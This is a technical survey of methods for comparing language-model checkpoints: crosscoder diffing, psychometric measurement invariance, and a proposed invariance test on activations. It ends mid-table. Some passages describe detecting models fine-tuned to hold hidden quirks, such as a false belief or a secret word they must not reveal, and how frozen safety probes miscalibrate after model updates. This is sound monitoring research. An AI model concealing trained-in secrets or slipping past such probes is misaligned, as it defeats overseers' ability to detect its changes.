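- **Transfer of steering vectors.** They extracted directions for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behavior in Llama and translated them into Qwen's activation space through the shared features. The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen behave much as the original made Llama behave.
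- **Synthetic data.** With 2,048 invented concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, reserved features recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but usually with more false positives.
- **An exclusivity score.** They trained a separate linear map between the models, steered each model with its own version of a feature, and had a language model rate how differently the two behaved. Reserved features received the top score more often than the most exclusive features of an ordinary crosscoder. A poor linear map could also produce a high score, however.

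The exclusive features included one in Qwen for Chinese Communist Party narratives, one in Llama for American exceptionalism, and one in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers had not expected the last of these. Steering with either of the first two changed answers in the model that had the feature and had almost no effect in the other model. Most exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method for finding candidates to test further.

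In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small models they had trained independently. Many features had similar decoder lengths in both models, but the cosines between the two decoders were near zero. Independently trained models have unrelated coordinates, so even an identical concept would usually have a cosine near zero. The authors' conclusion that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models share therefore doesn't follow.

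### Narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic may change activations only slightly and on few texts. A crosscoder gains little by reconstructing such a change, so it tends to spend its features on other things. Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for this case. It adds a term to the loss for predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

‖(h_tuned − h_base) − Σ f · (d_tuned − d_base)‖²

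The sum includes only the 80% of features that are not reserved for shared content. Part of the training data is replies to general prompts, half written by the base model and half by the fine-tuned model. Both models process every reply, which makes small differences between them easier to detect.

The Delta-Crosscoder paper tested its method on ten models fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a secret word they must not reveal. For each model, the researchers used steering and the texts that most strongly activated each top-ranked feature to check whether any of these features was linked to the quirk. Delta-Crosscoder found such a feature in all ten models, compared with six for Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' method and four for a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features.

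They also applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and every score for the non-shared features fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This shows that the method doesn't report differences between identical models. That is an easy test, though, because even harmless fine-tuning would change the activations a little. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but that rate counts only models in which the method found nothing useful, and those are misses, not false positives. In most cases, only the highest-ranked of the three features they examined had a systematic effect.

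A feature can have a high score even if the base model is able to use it. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed that they do when the researchers steered it with the baking feature. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model use a direction it could already respond to.

### Limits of a shared dictionary

A dictionary may reconstruct one model better than the other, which makes features seem to be missing from the model with the worse fit. Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder fit both models nearly equally well, explaining 88.1% of the variance for the base model and 87.0% for the chat model. But over whole replies, the chat model's reconstruction error contained at least as much of the behavioral difference between the two models as the features did.

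A dictionary with fixed sparsity can't show a change in how many features a model uses. If training raised the number of concepts active on a typical token from 100 to 200, a dictionary trained to use 100 features would still use 100 and leave the rest in the reconstruction error. A crosscoder can't give two models different counts under any sparsity rule, because both models share every feature activation. An autoencoder trained on the base model can show a change if it has a fixed activation threshold, but a change in the scale of the model's activations would also alter the count.

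The results also depend on the dictionary's size, training data and random seed. Minder and colleagues examined a crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the same layer of the same Gemma models, without the chat format. Of its 16,384 features, 265 were chat-only, whereas their own L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their Llama and Qwen crosscoder with three seeds. All three runs found the broad Chinese Communist Party feature, but only two found the American exceptionalism feature. A feature missing from one dictionary may therefore still exist in the model, and researchers who report a new feature should check that it reappears with other seeds.

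## What does psychometrics require before two groups are compared?

Psychologists face the same problem with questionnaires that interpretability researchers face with activations. If Germans score higher than Americans on a scale of attitudes toward immigration, their attitudes may differ, or the questions may work differently in the two countries. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has methods for telling these explanations apart, but the methods require several questions about the same attitude.

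### The definition and the factor model

The usual definition of measurement invariance goes back to Mellenbergh in 1989 and Meredith in 1993. Gunn (2019), in *Evaluation of Five Effect Size Measures of Measurement Non-Invariance for Continuous Outcomes*, writes it as

P(y | η, g) = P(y | η)

Here y is the answer to one question (an "item"), g is the group, and η is the latent variable, which nobody observes directly. The definition requires that two people with the same η have the same probability of giving each answer, whatever their group. The groups may still differ in η. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* treats invariance as a causal concept. In causal terms, group membership may affect the answers only through η.

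*Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) describes a question that probably fails this requirement. An international survey asked how important the right to civil disobedience is in a democracy. When researchers asked 3,695 people in six countries what they understood by the term, Canadians and Americans associated it with violence, unlike respondents in the other four countries. A Canadian and a Dane who value democratic rights equally could therefore give different answers.

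The standard model for testing invariance is the factor model, which has the same form as s = a + b·θ + e:

y = ν + λη + ε

The intercept ν is the offset, the loading λ is the slope, and ε is the error. If a group's mean on η is α, the group's mean answer is ν + λα.

Suppose two groups have the same true mean of 3 and the same intercept of 1, but their loadings are 1 and 2. Their observed means are 1 + 1·3 = 4 and 1 + 2·3 = 7, although they don't differ in the property at all. Two other explanations fit these means equally well:

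| What differs in the second group | Intercept | Loading | True mean | Observed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (first group, for comparison) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Loading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Intercept | 4 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| The property itself | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

With a single item, we can't use the means to tell these explanations apart. With several items, a real difference in η should shift every item's mean in proportion to its loading, whereas a change in one item's intercept shifts only that item's mean.

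### Four levels of invariance

Psychometricians distinguish four levels, each of which adds a condition to the one before.

| Level | What must be equal in all groups | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which items measure which latent variable | nothing yet |
| Metric | also the loadings | covariances and unstandardized regression slopes |
| Scalar | also the intercepts | also latent means |
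| Strict | also the error variances | also latent means |

Configural invariance establishes only that the same model applies in both groups. The loadings can still differ, as in the example with means of 4 and 7.

Under metric invariance, one unit of η produces the same change in the answers in every group. Researchers can then compare how attitudes vary with age in Germany and the United States, because a constant offset doesn't affect a covariance. Besides equal loadings, this comparison requires age to affect the answers only through η. Otherwise, part of the covariance would come from how older people read a particular question.

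Comparing the two countries' average attitudes requires scalar invariance, because a difference in intercepts adds directly to the difference in means. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that scalar invariance is enough to compare latent means when items have several ordered answer categories, but not when they have only two.

The original definition concerns the whole distribution of answers, so in the factor model it also requires equal error variances. Leitgöb and colleagues say that most applied studies don't test for this because error variances have no direct effect on comparisons of latent means.

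### How researchers test for invariance

A latent variable has no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to choose them. They often set the first group's mean to 0 and variance to 1, then assume that one item has the same intercept and loading in both groups. This item, called the anchor, puts the second group on the first group's scale.

Researchers then fit the configural, metric, scalar and strict models in that order. The chi-square statistic (χ²) measures how far the means and covariances implied by a model are from the observed ones. Each new set of equality constraints makes the fit at least slightly worse, so researchers test whether χ² rises by more than chance would explain.

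In *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, Fischer and Karl (2019) analyze data from 2,090 employees from countries including Brazil and New Zealand. Seven items covered helping colleagues and five covered suggesting improvements at work. Requiring equal loadings did not raise χ² significantly (an increase of 16.20 with 10 degrees of freedom, p = 0.09). Requiring equal intercepts raised it by a further 137.03 (p < 0.001), so by this test the groups' means were not comparable.

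In the chi-square test, any real misfit adds to χ² in proportion to the sample size. With 10 degrees of freedom, chance alone adds about 10, so misfit accounts for about 127 of the 137. In a sample of 100 people, the same misfit would add only about 6, giving an expected total of 16, which is below the 18.3 needed for significance. Intercepts are never exactly equal in two real populations, so a large enough sample will always lead to rejection, however small the differences.

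Researchers therefore also use the comparative fit index, or CFI:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

Here df is the model's degrees of freedom, and χ²₀ and df₀ belong to a baseline model in which the items are unrelated. The best possible CFI is 1. Sample size affects the top and bottom of the fraction about equally, so it largely cancels. By convention, researchers accept the stricter model if the CFI falls by no more than about 0.01. In Fischer and Karl's example, requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by 0.009, so the model that failed the chi-square test met this criterion.

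Gunn traces the cutoff to a 2002 paper by Cheung and Rensvold. Such cutoffs come from simulations of a limited range of conditions, and other simulations have led to different recommendations. Meade, Johnson and Braddy proposed a cutoff of 0.002 in 2008, and Fischer and Karl's example would fail it. For studies with more than ten groups, Rutkowski and Svetina suggested relaxing the limit to 0.02 for loadings but keeping 0.01 for intercepts.

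The CFI also depends on more than the size of the violation. Gunn cites a 2016 study by Kang, McNeish and Hancock in which it fell less as loadings increased. The formula suggests that this happens because strong loadings make the items highly correlated, so the baseline model fits very badly and the same extra misfit is a smaller fraction of the baseline misfit. A good questionnaire could therefore pass more easily than a poor one with the same bias. The CFI is also rather insensitive to differences in means, which is a drawback because the scalar test is about intercepts.

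The choice of criterion seems to affect published conclusions. *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) found that studies reporting indices such as the CFI tended to achieve higher levels of invariance. These indices may correct for an overly strict test, or they may pass scales that should fail.

These comparisons mean little if the configural model fits badly. Fischer and Karl warn that their configural model probably fit badly, despite a CFI of 0.94, so the later tests shouldn't be trusted. Hayduk (2016) argues in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* that invariance researchers have long neglected to test this first model properly.

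### What to do when invariance fails

Full scalar invariance is rare in survey data. Leitgöb and colleagues use three example items, which ask whether a country should welcome immigrants, support them on arrival and encourage them to come. Suppose the loadings are 1, 0.8 and 0.5 in both countries, and the second country's mean answers are higher by 1.0, 0.8 and 1.5. A single difference in attitude can't explain all three numbers, so at least one intercept must differ. The table shows three possible solutions that each reproduce the observed differences exactly.

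| | Observed difference | Intercept difference if "welcome" is the anchor | If "encourage" is the anchor | If spread as evenly as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 1.0 | 0 | −2.0 | −0.26 |
| Support | 0.8 | 0 | −1.6 | −0.21 |
| Encourage | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| **Difference in latent means** | | **1.0** | **3.0** | **1.26** |

**Partial invariance** keeps intercepts and loadings equal across groups for some items and lets the others differ. The first solution does this, because only "encourage" has a different intercept. Putnick and Bornstein found partial invariance in about a third of reported tests. A common rule is to have at least two invariant items, including the anchor. Another suggestion is to let no more than 20% of the parameters differ, though Gunn notes that this has no empirical support.

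The method works only if the anchor is itself invariant. If "encourage" is the anchor, the estimated attitude difference triples and the two invariant items appear biased. Researchers therefore need an invariant item to find out which items are invariant. One way around this circularity is to start with all items constrained to be equal across groups, repeatedly free the worst-fitting parameter until no large misfit remains, and then choose the item with the least sign of misfit as the anchor. In simulations by Jung and Yoon, this picked an invariant item 99.4% of the time. However, four of the six simulated items were invariant, and researchers don't know in advance whether most items in a real questionnaire are.

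Freeing parameters because they fit badly can also fit the model to chance features of the sample. Gunn recommends splitting the data, using one part to make the changes and the other to check the resulting model.

**The alignment method** automates the search. It starts from the configural model, in which every group has its own intercepts and loadings, and finds the latent means and variances that leave most items nearly equal across groups and a few very different. In the example it would also give the first solution. Leitgöb and colleagues' rule of thumb is that alignment works when fewer than 20% of the parameters differ, but they add that it can work even when half do. Its success depends on whether the true pattern is also the simplest one. If the intercepts of "welcome" and "support" had both in fact fallen, alignment would still identify "encourage" as the item that differs.

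**Approximate invariance** allows every intercept and loading to differ slightly between groups, using a Bayesian prior, which is an assumption about likely values that the researcher combines with the data. For example, the differences might have a prior mean of 0 and variance of 0.01, so that about 95% should lie within ±0.2. This works well when there are many small differences that cancel out, but badly when there is one large difference, because the normal prior favors spreading the discrepancy over all the items. With known loadings and a large sample, it would give the third solution, in which two sound items appear slightly biased and the biased one looks less biased than it is.

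Sometimes researchers should not make the comparison. Gunn cites a study of Dutch soldiers by Lommen, van de Schoot and Engelhard, in which the relation between post-traumatic stress and the reported symptoms differed before and after deployment. The experience of war probably changed how the soldiers perceived the symptoms. A difference in average scores would then reflect both a change in stress and a change in perception.

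### Separating response shift from true change

Response shift is a change in how people judge themselves rather than in the property being measured. Leitgöb and colleagues use job satisfaction as an example. An unexpectedly large raise may change what someone counts as good pay. This is called recalibration, and it affects the intercept. Someone may also come to care less about pay and more about free time. This is called reprioritization, and it affects the loading. A new parent may redefine job satisfaction to include time for childcare, in which case even configural invariance fails.

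If the configural model still holds, a method that Oort introduced in 2005 divides the change in an item's mean into three parts:

Δμ = Δν + Δλ · α₂ + λ₁ · Δα

These are recalibration, reprioritization and true change. The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the first and second measurement. Suppose an item's intercept rises from 1 to 1.5, its loading from 1 to 1.2, and the latent mean from 3 to 4. The observed mean then rises by 2.3, from 4 to 6.3. Recalibration accounts for 0.5 of this increase, reprioritization for 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and true change for 1.0, so more than half of the apparent improvement comes from changes in the measurement.

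This division is partly conventional. The reprioritization term includes an interaction of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which arises only because the loading and the latent mean both rose. A newer version of the method reports this interaction separately. Both versions still have the anchor problem, because they require a reference item whose intercept and loading haven't changed.

### The size of a violation: d_MACS

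A significance test doesn't indicate whether a violation is large enough to matter. Nye and Drasgow introduced a measure of its size in *Effect Size Indices for Analyses of Measurement Equivalence* (2011) and applied it to personality data from American, Greek and Chinese samples. For one item, it is

d_MACS = (1/SD) · √( ∫ (ŷ₁(η) − ŷ₂(η))² f₂(η) dη )

Here ŷ₁(η) and ŷ₂(η) are the answers that the two groups' models predict for someone at level η, so their difference is the bias at that level. The formula squares this bias, averages the square over f₂, the distribution of η in the second group, and takes the square root. Dividing by SD, the item's pooled within-group standard deviation, expresses the result in standard-deviation units, similar to Cohen's d for a difference between means.

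In this example, the groups have observed means of 4 and 7, and the item's pooled standard deviation is assumed to be 2. If only the intercepts differ, the bias is 3 at every level of η, so d_MACS is 1.5. If only the loadings differ, with values of 1 and 2, the bias equals η. When η has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in the second group, the average squared bias is 3² + 1² = 10, and d_MACS is √10 / 2 ≈ 1.58.

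The measure can reveal a problem that an overall test misses. In Fischer and Karl's data, the third helping item had a d_MACS of 0.399 even though equal loadings and intercepts had passed the CFI test. Conventions differ on how serious that is. Fischer and Karl treat values above 0.20 as small, 0.50 as medium and 0.80 as large. *Psychometric Validity of the Areas of Work Life Scale (AWS)*, a study of Mexican teachers and healthcare workers, uses cutoffs of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, so the item would fall just short of a small effect. *Review of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)*, which tested a depression questionnaire on Puerto Rican workers, treats values between 0.20 and 0.40 as moderate.

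Because d_MACS squares the differences, it has no sign. Two items with opposite biases can each have a high value even if the biases cancel in the total score. d_MACS also depends on the anchor. In the immigration example, the "encourage" item has an intercept difference of either 1.0 or 0, depending on which item the researcher chooses as the anchor.

### Is invariance really necessary?

Leitgöb and colleagues take the mainstream view that researchers can't meaningfully compare latent means without at least partial or approximate scalar invariance. The political scientist Christian Welzel has been a leading critic of this requirement. In *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2023), Welzel, Brunkert, Kruse and Inglehart argue that many failures of invariance come from the arithmetic of scales with fixed endpoints and aren't evidence that cultures understand the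 items differently.

If 50% of a country answers yes to one yes-or-no question and 65% to another, the highest possible correlation between the answers is 0.73. If 80% and 95% answer yes, it is 0.46. Loadings depend on these correlations, so they can differ between countries just because one country's averages are closer to the end of the scale.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that factor models for ordered categories already deal with this. Their argument is stronger on this point, because the objection is to treating short, bounded scales as continuous, and researchers can change the model without giving up the invariance test.

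Welzel also argues that a scale's links to other variables show its validity. In an early statement of this position, published by Rudnev (2016) in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complains that researchers discard scales with "meaningful, important and powerful" links to their expected correlates because the items don't cohere. Meuleman and colleagues answer that such links are themselves comparisons between countries and already assume that the scores are comparable. Poortinga and colleagues, in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, add that bias can affect these links too, and support this with simulations and earlier research on response styles. For example, if people in some countries tend to agree with any survey statement, two unrelated scales will correlate across countries. In their response, *Against the mainstream* (2023), Welzel and co-authors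 maintain that the artificial kind of non-invariance doesn't reduce a scale's power to explain and predict.

Both sides can be partly right, because a bias that hardly affects a correlation across many countries can ruin a comparison of two. Suppose the true means of many countries have a standard deviation of 1, and the biases in their observed means vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. A correlation of 0.80 between the true means and another variable would fall only to 0.72 with the observed means. But the observed difference between two countries with identical true means would have a standard deviation of about 0.7. Good external correlations therefore only weakly support a claim about one particular pair, which is the kind of claim researchers usually make when they compare two checkpoints.

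*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that psychometricians developed invariance testing largely to make the selection of students and employees fair to individuals. For that purpose, any effect of group membership on the answers is a bias. In research on culture, the same effect may be part of what the researcher wants to study, so removing every item that works differently in different countries could remove the cultural difference itself.

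A more fundamental objection is that the "true difference" isn't defined until someone chooses how to treat items that show different gaps between the groups. In the immigration example, the latent difference is 1.0, 1.26 or 3.0 depending on that choice, and the observed means can't determine which is right. Critics who hold this view see no statistical reason to prefer partial invariance or alignment to a simple model that treats all items as invariant and averages over their differing gaps. They would drop an item only if evidence from outside the model, such as a known translation error, showed that its bias had nothing to do with the concept.

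This objection is correct about the ambiguity, but invariance tests are still useful because without them a researcher might not notice that the items give conflicting results. Gunn suggests analyzing the data in several ways and investigating further if the conclusions differ greatly. In the example, the second country has the more favorable attitude under all three solutions, so the direction of the difference is better supported than its size.

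## How would an invariance test work on activations?

An invariance test could help show whether a score means the same thing in two checkpoints, but no published study appears to have run one on activations. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) rules out applying the psychometric methods directly to neural networks because they are designed for statistical techniques such as confirmatory factor analysis. That is too pessimistic, since a factor model only needs a table of scores, which activations can supply. The mapping and procedure below are a proposal, and nobody has shown that they work in practice.

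Suppose a researcher wants to know whether safety training made a model represent requests as more harmful. The terms translate as follows:

| Questionnaire study | Activation study |
|---|---|
| Person | Text |
| Question (item) | Readout, meaning one way of scoring the concept |
| Country (group) | Checkpoint |
| Attitude (latent variable) | How strongly the checkpoint represents the concept in the text |
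| Loading | Change in the readout per unit of the concept |
| Intercept | The readout's score on a text with none of the concept |
| Person whose attitude is known | Anchor text |

One readout might be the projection onto a difference-of-means direction at layer 12, and another might be the score of a probe at layer 20. The researcher fits every readout on the first checkpoint and applies it unchanged to both checkpoints, because refitting would be like rewording the questions for the second country. The test therefore suits checkpoints from one training run much better than models from different families, whose coordinates are unrelated.

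An invariance test requires at least four readouts. With three, a one-factor model has as many free parameters as there are variances and covariances to explain, so it fits almost any data perfectly.

### Readouts can share more than the concept

A factor model treats whatever the readouts have in common as the concept, including any mistake they all make. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, trained many linear readouts to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service. In the training data, opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. When only the opinion of the food changed, the "service" score in Qwen2.5-7B moved by 54% to 83% of the gap between good-service and bad-service reviews, even for readouts that were statistically as accurate as the best one.

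Four such readouts would correlate strongly and could pass every level of the test while measuring a mixture of opinions about service and food. Training on reviews in which the two opinions were unrelated reduced the effect to between 2% and 28% for the most accurate readouts. Readouts should therefore come from different datasets, with likely confounders balanced in each. Using several layers also helps, because two readouts of the same activation vector share much of their noise.

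### What each level requires

**Configural invariance** requires one factor to explain the correlations between readouts in both checkpoints. In a related comparison, *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) extracted directions for 16 psychological traits, such as loneliness and empathic concern, and compared the cosines between them with the correlations between the same traits in 272 Taiwanese students. The two patterns correlated at 0.66 in the instruction-tuned Qwen 14B but only 0.13 in its base model, as if instruction tuning had created the structure.

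In contrast, a second method, which used probes to predict the students' answers from activations, produced correlation patterns about equally close to the human one in both models (0.84 and 0.82). The probes had learned from human answers, which probably pushed their predictions toward the human pattern. Whether the structure seems to change therefore depends on the kind of readout. Hsu and colleagues compared each model with people rather than with the other model, so this wasn't an invariance test.

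**Metric invariance** requires a one-unit change in the concept to move each readout by the same amount in both checkpoints. Studies that reuse a probe on a later checkpoint usually report its AUROC. AUROC can't establish metric invariance because it depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score doubles.

**Scalar invariance** also requires each readout to have the same offset in both checkpoints. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) shows how AUROC can hide a change in offset. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one instruction-tuned and one trained on the reasoning of a stronger model. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test set. But at the original threshold, the probes flagged on the base models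 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and on the reasoning models 38% to 68%.

The offset or slope may have changed, or the reasoning models may really represent these requests as more harmful. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) had to model changes in both the average and spread of probe scores after updates. It also cites a proof that no correction based on unlabelled scores alone can restore a probe's calibration after every possible update. A researcher therefore needs some texts whose level is known.

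### How a change of scale can pass the test

The factor model for readout j is

yⱼ = νⱼ + λⱼη + εⱼ

where η is now the concept. Suppose training multiplies every readout by k and changes nothing else. The new scores are

k·yⱼ = k·νⱼ + λⱼ·(kη) + k·εⱼ

Nobody observes η directly, so kη can take its place as the concept in the model. The loadings then stay the same, and the variance of the concept is multiplied by k². The metric test passes even though the scale has changed, and the researcher would conclude that texts now differ more in harmfulness.

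The scalar test should catch this, since the intercepts have changed from νⱼ to k·νⱼ. But it also passes if the intercepts are proportional to the loadings, νⱼ = c·λⱼ. If α is the true mean of the concept, equal intercepts and loadings fit the new averages perfectly with a latent mean of

α′ = kα + (k − 1)c

In this example c is 2, the true mean is 0.5 in both checkpoints, and every readout doubles:

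| Readout | Intercept | Loading | Average before | Average after | Latent mean implied after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 7.5 | 15 | 3 |

The average rose from 0.5 to 3 in all three readouts, although the concept did not change. Adding a fourth readout that follows the same rule wouldn't help.

Intercepts can easily be proportional to loadings. If the readouts are projections onto vectors that point in nearly the same direction and differ mainly in length, a longer vector multiplies the intercept and the loading by the same factor. Subtracting each checkpoint's own average on neutral texts also makes them proportional, because it sets every intercept to zero.

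Even when the scalar test fails, the researcher may draw the wrong conclusion. If readout 3 had an intercept of 0, its average would rise from 1.5 to 3, implying a latent mean of 1. Readout 3 would then look like the only faulty one, and a researcher who let its intercept differ would still conclude from the other two that the mean had risen to 3.

The strict test helps distinguish a change of scale from a real increase in the concept's spread. Multiplying every readout by k multiplies the latent variance and every error variance by k². Since the same texts go through both checkpoints, a real increase in spread would not normally increase all the error variances by the same factor. If the latent variance and every error variance have quadrupled, a change of scale is the more likely explanation.

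Dividing activations by their typical norm before the test removes a uniform change of scale. It doesn't help with the invented checkpoint E, where projections along one direction doubled but the norm stayed the same. If all the readouts lie along that direction, they all still double and the problem remains.

### Anchor texts

Anchor texts can set the scale from outside the factor model. The researcher needs two kinds, neutral texts with a level of 0 and texts with a known amount of the concept, which can serve as level 1. If a readout's averages on these are s₀ and s₁, a new text with score s has the level

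(s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

Readout 1 in the table averages 4 on the neutral anchors and 6 on the other anchors before training, and 8 and 12 afterwards. The test texts average 5 before training and 10 after, halfway between the two anchor averages each time, so their level is 0.5 in both cases. Using only the neutral anchors would correct the offset but not the scale.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues came close to using anchors in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026). They trained models on synthetic documents to give them new beliefs, then checked whether the models had also started to treat unrelated made-up things as real. One of their tools was a truth probe fitted to the original model on 1,600 simple statements, such as facts about cities and comparisons of numbers. They rechecked the probe on similar statements in each fine-tuned model.

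In the Qwen3-14B chat models trained directly on the documents, the probe's AUROC on simple statements fell from 0.978 to 0.899 when there was no system prompt. The average probability it gave to the existence of real entities fell from 76% to 60%, while for made-up entities it rose from 45% to 50%. When the models themselves were asked to complete sentences about whether something was real, the probability they gave made-up entities rose from 6% to about 60%, while for real ones it stayed near 91%.

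A shallower slope could explain the probe's results, because it would pull high and low scores toward the middle. AUROC can't detect this, but the simple statements could serve as anchors. If the gap between the probe's average scores for true and false simple statements also shrank by about two thirds, most of the apparent change in belief would come from the measurement.

Anchors only help if training left their true level unchanged. In the invented checkpoint D, scores rose for the anchors along with every other text, so the anchored levels would show no change even if the rise was real. The scores can't show whether the anchors' true level changed, so the researcher has to argue on other grounds that it didn't, for instance that the training data was unrelated to the anchors and that both checkpoints respond to them in the same way.

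Related work on test questions suggests that the choice of anchors matters. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) chose anchor prompts with one statistical test of item bias and checked them with two others. The two other tests' rankings of prompts by bias correlated with the first test's ranking at only 0.36 and 0.24. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used as anchors the 63 mathematics problems whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. Between 34% and 63% of the other 187 problems differed significantly from English, depending on the language. Both studies chose their anchors using the data under test, which can make the anchors look more stable than they are.

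### A procedure

A researcher could run the test on two checkpoints of one model as follows:

1. Fit six or more readouts on the first checkpoint, using several datasets and layers, and freeze them.
2. Collect anchor texts at two known levels and a separate set of test texts that covers the whole range. None of them should overlap with the texts used to fit the readouts.
3. Run all the texts through both checkpoints, divide the activations by each checkpoint's typical norm, and record every readout.
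4. Fit the configural, metric, scalar and strict models on half of the test texts. If a readout misbehaves, let its parameters differ or drop it, and then check the revised model on the other half.
5. Convert the scores to anchored levels and compare the checkpoints on the second half. Repeat this with a different set of anchors and report both results.
6. As a control, rescale the first checkpoint's residual stream by 2, which leaves its outputs the same, and compare it with the original. The procedure should find no change.

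Editing the texts gives a further check that questionnaire researchers don't have. If an edit changes only how harmful a request is, every readout should move in proportion to its loading. Klein compared such edits with placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, to see how much the scores moved when nothing relevant had changed.

### Invariance tests on language models' answers

Published invariance tests for language models examine the models' answers rather than their activations. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ordered answer categories, to compare average scores between models and people or between models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) raises a similar concern that the same benchmark question may measure different things in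 different models.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times. The item about being inventive loaded 0.60 on open-mindedness for people but 0.25 for GPT-4, so the trait explained about 36% of the variance in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. The analysis left out 18 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to them every time.

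This is good evidence that the questionnaire works differently for GPT-4, but not a formal test of metric invariance. Sühr and colleagues compared standardized loadings from a principal component analysis, and these can differ just because one group's answers vary less. Also, the 100 "respondents" were repeated samples from one model, so their answers differed only because of random sampling and the earlier answers in each conversation.

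In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) formally tested whether questionnaire items have the same loadings for digital twins as for people. A digital twin is a language model that receives information about a real person and answers as that person would. Zhang and Ma linked items by their partial correlations and gave each item a loading based on its links to other items in the same group of items. They used a permutation test, which randomly reassigns the "person" and "twin" labels, to see which differences in loadings were larger than chance. On a 44-item personality questionnaire, no set of twins matched people on all the loadings, and more than half of the items differed significantly. On a second questionnaire, fewer than half did.

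The permutation test would suit activations if the researcher swapped the two checkpoints' scores within each text instead of shuffling all the labels freely. The loadings would be unsuitable, at least for questions of scale, because they are based on partial correlations. These stay the same when a readout's values double, so the method would miss a change of scale even in a single readout.

Lower variance in one group's answers doesn't always make the intercepts unequal. Zhang and Ma say it does, and they left out scalar invariance because twins' answers vary less than people's. If the answers to every item shrink toward that item's own average by the same factor, the model absorbs the change into the latent variance, and equal loadings and intercepts still fit. The intercepts will usually differ if the answers shrink toward a fixed point, such as the middle of the scale.

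Other researchers treat whole models as the respondents. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found five factors in 25 models' answers to 240 items. Without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor changed considerably, with a similarity to the original of 0.61, where 1 means identical. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, propose profiles of traits such as suggestibility and calibration, which researchers would monitor for drift. Like the questionnaire answers, these profiles would come from behavior, not activations.

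### Where the analogy fits badly

The standard test assumes independent groups, such as separate samples of Germans and Americans. It would misjudge the uncertainty here because the same texts go through both checkpoints. Suppose a readout has a standard deviation of 2 in each checkpoint, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9, and there are 100 texts. The standard error of the average change is 0.09, but a formula for independent groups gives 0.28. Models for repeated measurements, like those used to study response shift, handle this by letting each readout's errors correlate between checkpoints.

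It is also unclear what the sample represents. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers haven't settled whether a language model is an individual or a population. If texts are the respondents, researchers can use 10,000 of them to measure very precisely how two checkpoints differ on texts of that kind, but not to tell whether another run of the same training would produce the same difference.

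The result may depend on where in the prompt the researcher records activations. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes at the text's tokens transferred between checkpoints with little loss, yet post-training made the models' answers less sensitive to authorship on average. Laubrock then swapped activations between checkpoints in two models that had checkpoints from each training stage. From the middle layers onward, the change in answers followed the activations at tokens after the text rather than those at the text's tokens. An invariance test could therefore pass at the text's tokens but fail at the question that follows.

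The hardest problem is that training may have been meant to change the loadings. A request is as harmful after safety training as it was before. If η stands for the harmfulness of the text itself, it can't differ between checkpoints, and any change in the scores must come from the intercepts, loadings or errors. A failed metric test would then be a finding, for example that the model has become more sensitive to harm. If η stands for how strongly the model represents harm, it can change, and unequal loadings make that change hard to measure. The researcher has to choose between these definitions before running the test, because the same scores can support either.

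## How should the size of a training effect be expressed?

Even if two checkpoints' scores are on the same scale, a researcher has to choose a unit for the difference between them, and that choice can double the apparent size of a training effect.

### Four answers from one set of measurements

Suppose a researcher projects activations from trait texts and neutral texts onto a concept direction, before and after further training. Before the training, the gap between the two groups' average projections is 2, the standard deviation within each group is 2, and the typical activation norm is 100. Afterwards, they are 6, 3 and 200.

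| Unit for the gap | Before | After | Growth | Question it answers |
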